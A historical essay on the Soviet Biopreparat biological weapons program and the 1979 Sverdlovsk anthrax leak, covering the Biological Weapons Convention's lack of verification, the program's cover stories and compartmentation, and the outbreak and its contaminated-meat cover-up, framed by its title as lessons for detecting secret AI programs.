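# The Soviet Biopreparat program and the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax leak: how they were hidden, how they were found out, and what this implies for detecting secret AI programs

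## The treaty, the program and the laboratory in Sverdlovsk

Biopreparat was a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories through which the Soviet Union developed biological weapons. The Soviet government founded it in 1974, two years after signing a treaty that bans such weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg, in the Urals) and killed at least 66 people. The laboratory was not part of Biopreparat. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and that remained the official explanation until 1992. Western governments doubted it early on, but they had little idea how large the Soviet weapons program was until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

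The Soviet Union broke an arms control treaty in secret for nearly two decades, and outsiders later learned a good deal about how it did so. The case is therefore useful for studying whether anyone could detect a secret AI program, meaning AI development that a state or company hides from the governments, regulators or treaty partners entitled to know about it.

### What the treaty bans and what it leaves out

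The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), in *Biological Weapons Convention*, counts 189 parties and describes it as the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. Its central rule is Article I. In the U.S. Department of State's edition of the Convention, each party promises never to develop, make, store or otherwise obtain biological agents or toxins of types and in amounts that have "no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. The article also bans weapons and delivery systems designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

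Article I restricts microbes by purpose rather than by name, because medicine needs dangerous organisms too. A manufacturer cannot develop an anthrax vaccine without growing anthrax bacteria, and an army that wants to protect its soldiers has to study what an enemy might use. The Soviet Union did much legitimate work of this kind. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that military scientists in the city of Kirov developed anthrax vaccines for animals and people. The country vaccinated 140 million animals in 1960, and livestock deaths from anthrax fell from 30,500 in 1947 to 3,500 in 1960. The same program also did offensive work, often in the same institutes.

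The purpose test is sensible, but it makes violations hard to prove. A laboratory can hold anthrax bacteria without violating the treaty, so an investigator who finds them also has to show that the amount is larger than any vaccine work would need, that someone has built a bomb to carry them, or that the people in charge meant them for war.

The treaty gives outsiders very little help in showing any of this. It provides for no inspections, so a state that suspected Moscow had to gather evidence without access to the sites. Article V obliges the parties to consult one another when problems arise. Under Article VI, a state that believes another is cheating may complain to the United Nations Security Council, and should include all the evidence it has. The parties promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council then starts. But the Soviet Union was one of the Council's five permanent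 members, each of which can veto a decision under the UN Charter, so it could block an inquiry.

The negotiators knew about these gaps. When Britain tabled the first draft on 10 July 1969, its representative, Fred Mulley, said that verification in the usual sense was "simply not possible" for biological weapons. According to *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Feakes, 2023), a briefing by the head of the treaty's UN support unit, he argued that agents for hostile use are generally indistinguishable from those needed for medicine, and that a building no bigger than a small house or a large garage could produce a militarily significant quantity.

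The British draft did give the UN Secretary-General, who is not subject to a veto, a role in investigating a state's complaint that it had been attacked with biological weapons. The final treaty, which grew out of a Soviet redraft of March 1971, left this procedure out. In a written answer to parliament, the British minister Joseph Godber called the agreed text "the best available compromise" and warned that reopening the wording could put the whole treaty at risk (Hansard, 1971).

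Slides from the University of Maryland, which present the 2012 history of the Soviet program by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, list verification and a ban on research and development among the provisions that American and Soviet negotiators deleted from the British draft. The claim about verification seems too strong, given Mulley's speech. The deleted procedure dealt with attacks, so it would not have covered a hidden laboratory whose weapons had not been used. The final text still forbids states to "develop" the weapons but does not mention research, which left another grey area.

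Western governments had a further reason to settle, because the United States would give up nothing by signing. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the American stockpile destroyed, whatever other states did. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, credits that decision with helping to win over the socialist and non-aligned states, which had wanted to deal with chemical and biological weapons together.

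In December 1974 Fred Iklé, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, recommended that the Senate ratify the treaty. In his *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, he conceded that compliance was difficult to verify in relatively closed societies, especially where development was concerned. He supported ratification anyway because the weapons had doubtful military value, they were morally repugnant, and a widely accepted ban might discourage a secret competition in biology. He added that the treaty should not become a precedent for agreements where those conditions did not hold. His case rested mainly on the first reason, which depended on other governments sharing the American view of the weapons, and the Soviet leadership did not share it. France abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the text in 1971, partly because it thought the international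 controls inadequate.

That left each government to check its own compliance. When the Soviet government ratified the treaty in 1975, it announced that it had no biological weapons, according to the University of Maryland slides. Later attempts to add inspections failed. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) describes six years of talks on an additional agreement, which produced a text with more than 1,000 disputed passages. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the chairman's compromise.

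### Two Soviet programs

The Soviet biological weapons effort had two main halves. Biopreparat was one, and the laboratory that leaked in 1979 belonged to the other, though writers often use "Biopreparat" as a name for the whole effort.

The older, military half began in about 1928 and in its later decades answered to the Fifteenth Directorate, a small group within the Soviet General Staff. The University of Maryland slides list five establishments under the Ministry of Defence: institutes in Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, a medical academy in Leningrad that probably did only defensive work, and an open-air test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

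The Sverdlovsk institute stood inside a closed base, Compound 19. According to Zilinskas, the ministry took over an infantry school there after the Second World War, fitted it with laboratories and production equipment, and said its purpose was research on military hygiene. The first scientists and technicians started work in 1949. The institute's main task was to produce pathogens in bulk for weapons, which helps explain why an accident there could kill people outside the base.

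Biopreparat came a quarter of a century later. On 24 April 1974 the Main Administration of the Microbiological Industry, a civilian agency, issued the order that created it. Two months later it received existing factories at Berdsk, in Siberia, and Omutninsk, near Kirov. These were dual-use plants, meaning that they served permitted and forbidden purposes alike: they made civilian products in peacetime and could switch to biological agents in a war. Its first head was a general on the reserve list. Its most important parts were:

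- an institute at Obolensk, south of Moscow, for work on bacteria
- an institute at Koltsovo in Siberia, later known as Vector, for work on viruses
- the Institute of Highly Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad, whose director, Vladimir Pasechnik, became the first major defector
- an institute at Lyubuchany, near Moscow, for research on the immune system and vaccines
- a development and production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan

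There were also some 40 smaller institutes, workshops and reserve factories. Totals vary depending on which sites are included. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and plants, but that figure also includes sites under the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. The agriculture ministry had its own program against crops and livestock.

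The usual estimate of Biopreparat's staff, 30,000 to 40,000, comes from the historian Anthony Rimmington, who wrote a book on the organisation in 2021. It is a reconstruction, because the Soviet state never published a payroll, and no one outside Russia can check it against the files. It also counts everyone in the network, which by the late 1980s controlled domestic production of vaccines and antibiotics, so it is a poor guide to how many people knowingly worked on weapons. A higher figure of up to 65,000 covers the whole Soviet biological weapons program.

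Zilinskas gives Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the party leadership, much of the credit for the decision to build a second program just as the treaty was taking shape. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov saw that the leadership would pay for modern biology if it seemed likely to produce new weapons. Many officials also seem to have doubted that the Americans had ended their own program. Until 1971, the United States had fed Moscow false hints that it was continuing. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this deception "a horrendous mistake", but its effect is uncertain. According to the University of Maryland slides, no available Politburo document mentions the operation, and none of the former insiders had heard of it.

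Military scientists worked with Biopreparat's staff, and after the 1979 accident production moved from Compound 19 to Biopreparat's plant at Stepnogorsk. These links are probably one reason people confuse the two halves of the program.

Outsiders know less about the military half of the program, which caused the accident, than about Biopreparat. Almost everything in print about the program comes from people who worked for Biopreparat. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* that Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists and dozens of other sources, while the official archives stayed closed. The officers who ran the military half have only denied that the program existed or that it was offensive.

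### Three forms of anthrax

Anthrax is a disease of grazing animals. The bacterium that causes it, *Bacillus anthracis*, survives in soil for decades as a spore, a dormant and very tough form of the cell. People normally catch it from animals or animal products, and hardly ever from one another. The form of the illness depends on how the spores enter the body.

Cutaneous anthrax, by far the most common form, starts when spores enter a cut in the skin. It produces a sore with a black scab, and nearly everyone recovers with antibiotics. It mostly affects herders, butchers and people who handle hides. Gastrointestinal anthrax comes from eating meat from an infected animal and affects the throat or the gut. It is much rarer and far more dangerous. Inhalation anthrax comes from breathing in spores. It begins like influenza, then the patient suddenly collapses, and it usually kills untreated patients.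 It is very rare in nature because spores in soil or on a carcass seldom get into the air in large enough numbers to infect someone. Most of the known cases before 1979 came from workplaces such as mills that processed goat hair and wool.

The form of the disease is therefore evidence about its source. Bad meat should cause gut cases among people who ate from the same animal and some skin cases among those who butchered or prepared it, but not a wave of lung cases. A cloud of spores should cause mainly lung cases, and its victims may have nothing in common except where they were when it passed. If dozens of people in one city fall ill with inhalation anthrax, and they do not all work in the same mill, a natural explanation is very hard to find.

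The forms of anthrax can be hard to tell apart at the bedside. In the last stage the bacteria spread through the blood, so a patient who breathed in spores may also bleed in the gut or the brain. The best evidence comes from an autopsy. A pathologist looks for where the infection first took hold, and in particular whether the worst damage is in the lymph nodes of the chest or those of the abdomen. Soviet officials said that the victims in Sverdlovsk had died of the gastrointestinal form, so the dispute was largely about where the infections had started.

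### Timeline, 1972–1994

Sources disagree about when Pasechnik defected. Zilinskas puts it in March 1989, while the University of Maryland slides and other accounts put it in October.

- 10 April 1972: The Biological Weapons Convention opens for signature in Washington, London and Moscow.
- 24 April 1974: A Soviet civilian agency founds Biopreparat.
- 26 March 1975: The convention enters into force.
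- April 1979: Anthrax spores escape from Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk.
- 1980: The parties hold their first conference to review the treaty.
- September 1986: The second review conference agrees on a yearly exchange of information.
- 1986–1988: General Pyotr Burgasov defends the official Soviet account of the outbreak in Geneva and the United States.
- October 1989: Pasechnik defects to Britain.
- 15 May 1990: The United States and Britain formally accuse Moscow, in private, of violating the treaty.
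- January 1991: American and British experts visit four Biopreparat sites.
- September 1991: The third review conference asks government experts to study ways of verifying the treaty.
- December 1991: The Soviet Union dissolves.
- 11 April 1992: President Boris Yeltsin decrees an end to Russian work on offensive biological weapons.
- June 1992: A team under the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson begins fieldwork in the former Sverdlovsk.
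- September 1992: Russia admits the Soviet violation in a joint statement with the United States and Britain.
- Autumn 1992: Ken Alibek, until that year Biopreparat's first deputy director, defects to the United States.
- September 1993: The government experts report on 21 possible verification measures.
- September 1994: A special conference of the parties agrees to start negotiations on strengthening the treaty.
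- November 1994: Meselson's team publishes its study of the outbreak in the journal *Science*.

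## How a program of tens of thousands of people was kept secret

### Why Soviet leaders thought cheating worthwhile

Soviet leaders decided on the second program sometime between 1969 and 1971, before they signed the treaty. Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision, including the high probability of keeping the program secret. A weapon that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone, but secrecy gave the leadership the chance to surprise an enemy with weapons against which it had no defence.

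General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military half of the program, also had to persuade army officers who saw little use for biological weapons now that the country had nuclear missiles. Igor Domaradsky, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later published his memoirs, claimed that the old program was so unproductive in the late 1960s that the military command considered ending it. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons helped the doubters, since the Americans had given a lack of military usefulness as a reason. Smirnov could have argued that the renunciation was fake and that the work had moved to universities and private companies. Zilinskas thinks he probably did, but no document shows it.

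Soviet weapons scientists' belief that the United States was cheating is well documented. All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the Americans were developing biological weapons. Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), describes one such meeting in 1975. A KGB officer told Alibek, then a new recruit, that a treaty banned biological weapons and that the United States had signed it too, but that "the Americans are lying". Alibek believed him. According to the University of Maryland slides, the KGB never presented any evidence for the claim.

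There is much less evidence for the people who made the decision. The American deception operation overlapped in time with the decision. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as writing that the false belief that the American program was still running "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work. The FAS summary more cautiously suggests that the operation may have reinforced an existing belief. But the absence of any mention in the Politburo papers counts against both versions, and the heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew the belief was false. Zilinskas has no doubt that they saw raw reports showing that the American program had closed.

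The slides also list the opposite motive, that the American program had ended and the Soviet Union could gain an advantage by continuing alone. Brezhnev, the party leader, reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the country would "string along with the capitalists" for their credits and technology while continuing its large military programs. A leader who thought this way didn't need to believe the Americans were cheating. The deception may have helped Smirnov win over doubtful generals, and it certainly gave the KGB's story some support, but it's hard to show that it caused the decision.

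### A civilian agency with a military customer

Officials presented Biopreparat as a state pharmaceutical agency. This civilian label hid its real client, the Ministry of Defence, from foreigners and most Soviet citizens. Staff called the ministry "the Customer". Military staff had to pass as civilians. Alibek wore his uniform when he first reported for duty at the Omutninsk plant, and his new commander told him off for it. Later, as a colonel, he never wore it. He carried two versions of the internal passport that every Soviet citizen needed, one giving his military rank and the other describing him as a civilian employee.

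The institutes had to do some real civilian work to maintain their cover. According to the Maryland slides, this made up 15 percent of their work and was meant to give the local population something to see. The program's budget was also hidden. Alibek and Handelman report that the state planning committee set up a special department for it, headed by a general, because the government thought the figures too secret for the civilian officials who handled the rest of the economy.

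Because Biopreparat was officially a pharmaceutical agency, it could buy equipment abroad. When Alibek was transferred to the plant at Berdsk in 1976, he found hundreds of unopened boxes of laboratory equipment, most of it from the United States and Britain. The boxes held American and Japanese fermenters (the tanks in which industry grows microbes), Czechoslovak reactors and French flasks. Soviet agents also legally bought microbe strains from foreign universities and companies.

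Moscow could not erase the records of these purchases, because the sellers kept them. But each order looked like ordinary business, and a country with a backward drug industry had good reason to import fermenters. To see anything odd, someone would have had to add up orders from several countries and find out where the machines had gone. If anyone tried this, the attempt did not expose the program before the defectors did.

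At least once, a car with American diplomatic plates parked opposite Biopreparat's headquarters, a yellow-brick mansion on a small Moscow street. Several people got out, looked at the fence, and drove off. The building's KGB commander said there was nothing to worry about, but he kept security tighter than usual for weeks. Someone at the embassy may have had the address, or the visitors may have been lost.

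### Factories with a second purpose

The dual-use plants hid the capacity to produce weapons from neighbours, foreign observers and many of their own workers. Omutninsk officially made pesticides and other agricultural chemicals, and it did produce them. More than ten thousand people lived and worked on the site. Trucks came and went, children played in one part of the compound, and the guards at the gate wore no uniforms. Workers in the pesticide building did not know that the young officers who joined them were training for weapons work. They thought the officers were pampered graduates and made them scrub floors.

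A reserve plant also helps a cheat because it may contain no weapons in peacetime. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes the factory at Stepnogorsk as ready to produce anthrax by the ton once Moscow ordered it. A visitor on an ordinary day might have found equipment too large for its stated purpose, which is suspicious but proves little.

The arrangement was awkward to run. Berdsk, for example, depended on other sites for the material it was meant to handle in wartime, and it had no research laboratory to check its work until headquarters ordered one.

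Biopreparat could not hide its buildings. The plant at Omutninsk supposedly made pesticides, but a concrete wall and an electric fence surrounded its working area. In the mid-1970s, buses brought prisoners from a nearby labour camp every day to put up new buildings, under a secret contract between Biopreparat and the interior ministry. The townspeople could see all this but seem to have thought little of it, because secret factories were so common. Omutninsk had made weapons since the time of Peter the Great, and according to Alibek, the commission that ran Soviet military production effectively controlled two thirds of the country's industrial enterprises.

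The agriculture ministry put many of its weapons sites in the middle of towns to disguise the military connection. Alibek grew up across the street from one of these sites, a factory in Alma-Ata, then the capital of Soviet Kazakhstan. He and his friends used to crawl through the fence to play among the rusting machinery. He learned what the factory had made only many years later, while reading old reports.

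### A different story for each audience

A curious person might still see that a "pesticide factory" handled dangerous microbes behind a guarded fence. Soviet security officials prepared for this with a system of cover stories, which they called legends. The Maryland slides describe three levels:

- The open legend, for the general public, was that an institute did civilian work.
- The closed legend, for people who had noticed that the place was secret, was that it worked on defence against biological attack. The code name for this was Problem 5.
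- The truth was that it worked on offensive weapons, under the code name Ferment. Only people with a special permit, the "F clearance", were supposed to know this.

The second story did more than the first to keep the program secret. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) gives the example of a provincial official who wondered what a local Biopreparat institute was doing. He would hear that the research was defensive and therefore secret. This explained the guards, the microbes and the refusal to say more, and the treaty allows defensive research. Anyone who saw through the first story would come to the second and probably look no further.

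Problem 5 also helped keep the weapons program secret. The health ministry ran it, mainly through the anti-plague system, a network of institutes that protected the country from dangerous diseases. Its scientists, except perhaps some of the directors, knew nothing about Ferment, so they could sincerely deny working on weapons. Biopreparat's weapons scientists did know about Problem 5, because it was their cover story.

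Alibek was first told the closed legend, the cover story that the work was defensive. The man who recruited him in 1975 said only that the job had "something to do with biological defense", and the KGB's forms at Omutninsk contained the same claim. Alibek assumed from the start that this was not the whole story, but admits he was too flattered to care.

His memoir also shows that secrecy was weakest among the program's own staff. Officials at headquarters pretended that the secretaries did not know what the agency did, and made them leave the room whenever secret papers came in. Alibek's driver took him to meetings at army headquarters and overheard bits of conversation, and Alibek imagined that the man had drawn his own conclusions. Cover stories like these become less convincing to people who come to work every day, and the evidence of the deception is mostly what insiders remember.

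### What each person was allowed to learn

Compartmentation kept the program's staff from learning about one another's work. Institutes used post office box numbers as addresses, and Alibek's first letter of assignment gave only a box number. Even Politburo papers referred to biological weapons as "Special Problems". The only photocopier at Biopreparat's headquarters was in a KGB-run file room that only security staff, Alibek and the director could enter. When a KGB officer brought papers to Alibek's desk, the officer had to stay in the room while Alibek read them.

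Zilinskas infers from a set of interviews that very few people knew about the program, even in the General Staff. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed former Soviet planners and analysts about military strategy, and he did not find the words "biology" or "biological" anywhere in the two volumes that resulted. More people may have known than this suggests, since a planner who knew had good reason not to discuss a treaty violation with Americans.

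Biopreparat's scientists could learn more about the military half of the program than their clearance allowed, because army colleagues talked about it at work and when relaxing with them. Alibek found that he learned more on a smoking break than from a month of memos. But this gossip mostly stayed among people who already had secrets to protect.

The secrecy made the program less effective and probably more dangerous to the people in it. After an accident at one laboratory, health ministry doctors wanted to isolate the infected workers, but the general in charge objected that this would only stir up the staff. Parts of the state also spied on each other. Domaradsky and a co-author describe how KGB agents broke into the safe of a plague researcher in Rostov and took his handwritten notes.

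Secrecy may have done the most harm to Soviet strategy. More than sixty years after the program began, outsiders still do not know whom the Soviet army meant to attack with these weapons, or in what circumstances. According to the Maryland slides, the army may have built an enormous research and production system without a convincing way to use it. No parliament or independent office could ask about this, and the officials who controlled the information could later mislead even Gorbachev.

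### Closed places and missing publications

The state also controlled where people went and what they could write. The most sensitive work took place on closed sites such as Compound 19 and the test island in the Aral Sea. Biopreparat teams travelled to the island every April and stayed for four or five months. They could not tell their families where they were going or why. The government built a whole research town at Obolensk. Alibek compares the system with the Soviet nuclear complex, which also had closed cities but was much larger.

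Some sites were less tightly sealed. The young officers at Omutninsk could go into town in the evenings, and over drinks in its only restaurant they argued about whether they should be doing this work. One of them, a friend of Alibek's, could not see how doctors could take part in it. Nobody in Alibek's group left the program, though Alibek tried to after about four months. He travelled five hours by train to post a letter to his father, hoping that the KGB would not intercept it so far from the base, but still kept the wording vague. His father, a wounded war veteran, asked the defence minister to transfer his son. The minister replied warmly that the country could not spare him.

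Limits on movement and foreign travel kept unhappy staff inside the country, where their knowledge was less of a threat to secrecy. But these limits conflicted with the civilian cover, because people would expect the head of a civilian institute to have foreign contacts. Pasechnik, who headed one such institute, was visiting France in 1989 when he asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. An openly military program could probably have kept him at home more easily.

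Censorship extended to the treaty. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the convention had come into force but did not print Article I, which contains the ban, or Article II, which requires states to destroy their stocks or turn them to peaceful use. The sources disagree about what the scientists knew. According to the University of Maryland slides, scientists at the defence ministry's institutes heard about the treaty along with the claim that the Americans were breaking it, while Biopreparat's scientists say nobody told them. The Biopreparat scientists' claim does not match Alibek's account of his KGB briefing. He was an army officer posted to Biopreparat, so he may have heard things that civilian colleagues did not. It is also more comfortable for a former weapons scientist to say he had never heard of the ban.

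Scientific journals were another place to look for signs. The treaty permits defensive research, so one would expect a country with a large defensive program to publish some of it. Zilinskas points out that the Soviet literature described none. Anti-plague scientists did publish papers that would have counted as defensive research, but they never labelled them as defence against biological weapons. The American program had published a large amount of information in the 1960s, and Soviet weapons scientists used it.

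Missing papers are a weak clue, however, and were especially weak here because Lysenko had set Soviet biology back by decades. A foreign reader who noticed how little a new institute published could reasonably conclude that it wasn't very good. Zilinskas described the gap in publications in 2006, when he already knew about the secret weapons work behind it.

### A treaty with no right to look

These methods worked partly because nobody had the right to test them. The pesticide cover story at Omutninsk only had to convince the neighbours and perhaps an analyst with a satellite photograph, because no foreign microbiologist could inspect the plant and ask for production records.

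The Politburo's behaviour suggests this mattered a good deal. Papers kept by Vitaly Kataev, an official on the party's Central Committee staff, show that by November 1986 the Politburo was planning to destroy its weapon stockpiles and the production lines for filling weapons. According to the slides, the plan changed because negotiations on a separate chemical weapons treaty were likely to bring foreign inspectors into the country. The original timetable was 18 months, but the defence ministry and Biopreparat obtained extensions into 1990, and advanced research never stopped.

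So the prospect of visits achieved something that eleven years of a legal ban had not. But Soviet leaders responded mainly by planning to remove the most incriminating evidence, and they kept the research, which is easier to explain away. Meanwhile, their annual declarations under the biological treaty claimed that the Soviet Union had only a defensive program. These false declarations were also evidence of the secret program, but they became useful only once other evidence contradicted them.

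The lack of inspections also made it easier for Soviet officials to keep accusing the Americans. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a small delegation to former American weapons laboratories that the US government was converting to cancer research. He complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas quotes a reporter from *Science* who wondered whether the Russians suspected that weapons work was continuing. A short tour could not have settled the matter, and the treaty that both countries had just signed provided no better way to check.

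### How many people knew

Alibek counts more than 60,000 people in the program, but very few of them knew the whole secret.

The Maryland slides name only four people who knew "everything" in about 1990: Gorbachev, the defence minister, the head of the KGB and the party secretary for the defence industry. They add that the military production commission presumably knew as well. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, 30 of 4,200 employees had the F clearance, which meant the state had officially told them that the work was offensive. If the same share held across Biopreparat's 30,000 employees, a little over 200 had the clearance. This is a rough guess from one institute, and it leaves out the defence ministry's own scientists, many of whom knew what they were making.

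Far more people must have guessed the work's purpose. Domaradsky said that you would have had to be practically a baby not to understand it, but Zilinskas writes that most of the scientists, engineers and technicians on the program were unaware of its ultimate purpose. Alibek's account falls in between. Some of his fellow students guessed that he was heading for secret biological work before he had left medical school, while the pesticide workers at Omutninsk suspected nothing.

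Domaradsky's account differs from the clearance figures partly because he was talking about what an intelligent person could work out, while the figures show whom the state had told. He also mixed with senior scientists, who had more evidence to reason from than a technician who looked after one machine.

A technician who had only guessed the truth could have done little to help a foreign government detect the program. He could have offered a suspicion and the location of one building, and the closed legend supplied an innocent explanation for both. He would also have risked prison. Those who knew enough to describe the whole program had good salaries and high status, and many of them believed that the Americans were doing the same. The state therefore had to keep the loyalty of only a few hundred people, or perhaps a few thousand, and make sure that the rest of the 60,000 knew too little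 to reveal much.

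## The 1979 anthrax release and how it was covered up

In April 1979, hundreds of patients, their families and the staff of ordinary city hospitals saw the effects of an accident in the weapons program. None of them worked for the program or had signed a secrecy agreement.

### What went wrong at Compound 19

On Monday 2 April 1979, a steady north-northwest wind blew across Compound 19 and over the southern districts of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues later concluded in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) that anthrax spores had escaped from the base into that wind during the day, but they did not find out why.

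The leak is usually blamed on a missing filter. Alibek, who did not work at Compound 19, wrote in his memoir that he had been told about it. In his version, as summarised in a Los Angeles Times report reprinted in Dawn, one shift removed a clogged air filter and left a note asking the next shift to replace it. The note went missing or nobody acted on it, and several hours passed before anyone noticed. Alexander Pashkov, a Sverdlovsk journalist making a documentary in 1992, heard a similar account from a retired counterintelligence officer who had served in the city. According to a New York Times report reprinted in the NZ Herald, the officer told him that telephone intercepts at the laboratory had revealed that a technician forgot to put a safety filter back.

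Leitenberg and Zilinskas cite Russian sources who describe a defect in a production building's air exhaust system. One of these sources dates the release to the evening or night of 2–3 April, later than Meselson's team does.

These accounts overlap, since a filter is part of an exhaust system, but they differ on whether a person or a machine failed. Both filter stories are second-hand. Their agreement is some evidence, but they may come from the same talk inside the security services. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a review of laboratory accidents, presents the missing filter as fact, which is more than the evidence supports. *Epidemic of Mystery*, from the opening of David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), mentions the filter but calls the cause "still unknown". Officials at the base told Russian reporters in the early 1990s that they had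 been working on a better vaccine and knew of no escape.

### A week without a diagnosis

On Wednesday 4 April Yakov Klipnitzer, chief doctor at Hospital No. 20 in the south of the city, telephoned Margarita Ilyenko, who ran the smaller Hospital No. 24. Two patients had died of what looked like severe pneumonia, and he thought they were hers, but she knew nothing about it. The next day he rang again to report more deaths. *Epidemic of Mystery* describes patients arriving at both hospitals with fever, coughs, vomiting and chest pains. Some felt better after first aid and set off for home, but were later found unconscious in the street. Roza Gaziyeva, the head of admissions at Hospital No. 20, saw four patients die during her night shift on 5–6 April.

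The doctors gave these dates from memory, so the dates may be off by a few days. The earliest illness Meselson and colleagues recorded began on 4 April, and the earliest death they could date was on 8 April. But they had no date for four of the 66 deaths, so a few people may have died earlier.

Alibek heard that the military had told hospital officials to prepare for some kind of infectious disease but had not told the civilian authorities about the accident. If such a warning went out, it doesn't seem to have reached Ilyenko, judging by her surprise on the telephone.

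Pathologists identified the disease through autopsies. On 10 April, Hospital No. 40 called in Faina Abramova, a retired pathologist, to examine a 37-year-old man who had recently done reserve duty at Compound 32, the army base next to Compound 19. She found infection in his lungs and lymph nodes, and a ring of bleeding around his brain. She and her colleagues consulted textbooks and concluded that it looked like anthrax. While dancing at a reception that evening, she whispered this to Lev Grinberg, a younger pathologist she had trained. He could not think where anthrax would come from in Sverdlovsk. The next day he saw similar bleeding in the lungs and lymph nodes of three women at Ilyenko's hospital, and a laboratory confirmed the anthrax bacterium.

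By the end of that day, 11 April, at least 21 of the 66 known victims were dead, based on the dates in the case table that Meselson's team published. Anyone at Compound 19 who knew about the escape could have given the hospitals the diagnosis a week earlier. Guillemin (2002), in *The Political Determinants of Delayed Diagnosis*, argues from this case that secrecy can directly cause late diagnosis in fatal epidemics. It is harder to say how many people an early warning would have saved. Antibiotics work well against anthrax only if treatment starts early, and the victims died an average of about three days after their first symptoms. People also kept dying after the doctors knew they were treating anthrax.

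Hospital staff were also frightened. When word spread that the disease was infectious, some refused to come to work, and others refused to go home in case they infected their families. Until they were told it was anthrax, they could not know that their patients were almost no danger to them.

### The emergency response

On about 10 April a regional commission, which included the Soviet deputy health minister, took over from a district one. From 12 April it sent most suspected cases to Hospital No. 40, which had separate areas for screening, skin infections, intensive care and autopsies. Doctors there gave antibiotics and anti-anthrax serum and put some patients on artificial respiration. As a precaution, burial teams placed the dead in coffins with chlorinated lime, a disinfectant, and buried them all in one sector of a city cemetery. Meselson's team later copied names and dates from the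 grave markers there.

Medical teams visited patients' homes across the city. They disinfected kitchens and sickrooms, gave the antibiotic tetracycline to the rest of the household, and collected samples of meat. In the part of the Chkalovsky district where most of the patients lived, fire brigades washed building exteriors and trees, police shot stray dogs, and several dirt streets were paved with asphalt.

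In mid-April, clinics in the district began offering an anthrax vaccine to healthy people aged 18 to 55. Of the roughly 59,000 people eligible, about 80 percent received at least one dose. The last victim in the case table, a 28-year-old man, fell ill on 12 May and died four days later.

The vaccine and the antibiotics protected people whatever the source of the infection, so these measures were not all for show. Posters advertising the vaccinations named anthrax, so inside the city the authorities were hiding the source of the disease but not the disease itself.

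Officials told the city that people were catching anthrax from meat. Several measures made this explanation more believable while also protecting people. Newspaper articles and posters warned against uninspected meat and contact with sick animals, and officials at checkpoints on the roads from the south seized uninspected meat and burned it. This removed a real but small danger, since livestock south of the city did have anthrax. It also gave drivers who saw the fires more reason to believe that meat was the problem. A leaflet dated 18 April contained advice to buy meat only in shops and not to slaughter animals without permission. But it also listed cough as a symptom, ahead of abdominal pain, which was useful to someone who had breathed in spores.

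The washing fits the meat story badly, because officials who believed that people had caught anthrax from eating contaminated meat had little reason to hose down trees. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* (2020) claims that the washing made matters worse by stirring settled spores back into the air. Meselson and colleagues think this could have caused few infections, if any, because settled spores do not easily rise again.

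The false explanation probably did more harm by directing antibiotics to the wrong people. Protecting a family makes sense if its members shared contaminated meat, but after an airborne release, antibiotics are needed by everyone who was in the path of the cloud. That included the whole day shift at the ceramics factory south of the base, where at least 18 workers fell ill. Anthrax spores can lie in the lungs for weeks before they cause disease, and at least 13 of the dead first felt ill on or after 20 April, more than a week after the laboratory confirmed anthrax. Offering a course of antibiotics to everyone in the downwind area might have saved some of them, but the authorities would have had to disclose where the cloud had gone.

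### The origin of the contaminated-meat story

Two senior men, Vladimir Nikiforov and Pyotr Burgasov, came from Moscow to deal with the outbreak. Nikiforov was a respected infectious disease specialist who had studied anthrax throughout his career. Burgasov, the deputy health minister on the regional commission, had worked at Compound 19 in the 1950s. On the afternoon of 12 April, Nikiforov gathered the doctors and asked for their findings. Abramova, who spoke last, told him it was anthrax, and he agreed. Burgasov then announced that the source was contaminated meat from a village about 15 kilometres away, and nobody in the room objected.

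Burgasov was the first official known to have told the story to the city's doctors, but he may not have invented it. In Statecraft's interview *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, Meselson, a biologist, says he is sure that it began with the staff of Compound 19. He thinks a commander who had just killed dozens of Soviet citizens would not have told Moscow and would have blamed bad meat instead. This is a guess about motives, but if it is right, some of the officials who repeated the story in April may have believed it.

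The tainted-meat story was plausible because animal anthrax had occurred in the region since before the 1917 revolution, and sheep were dying of it in villages south of the city. A commission of vets and local officials recorded that Abramovo, a village 50 kilometres from the base, lost seven sheep and a cow between 5 and 10 April. Meselson's team later concluded that the cloud that infected people in the city had also infected the animals, but a visitor in April 1979 would have seen only dead sheep and a vet's report.

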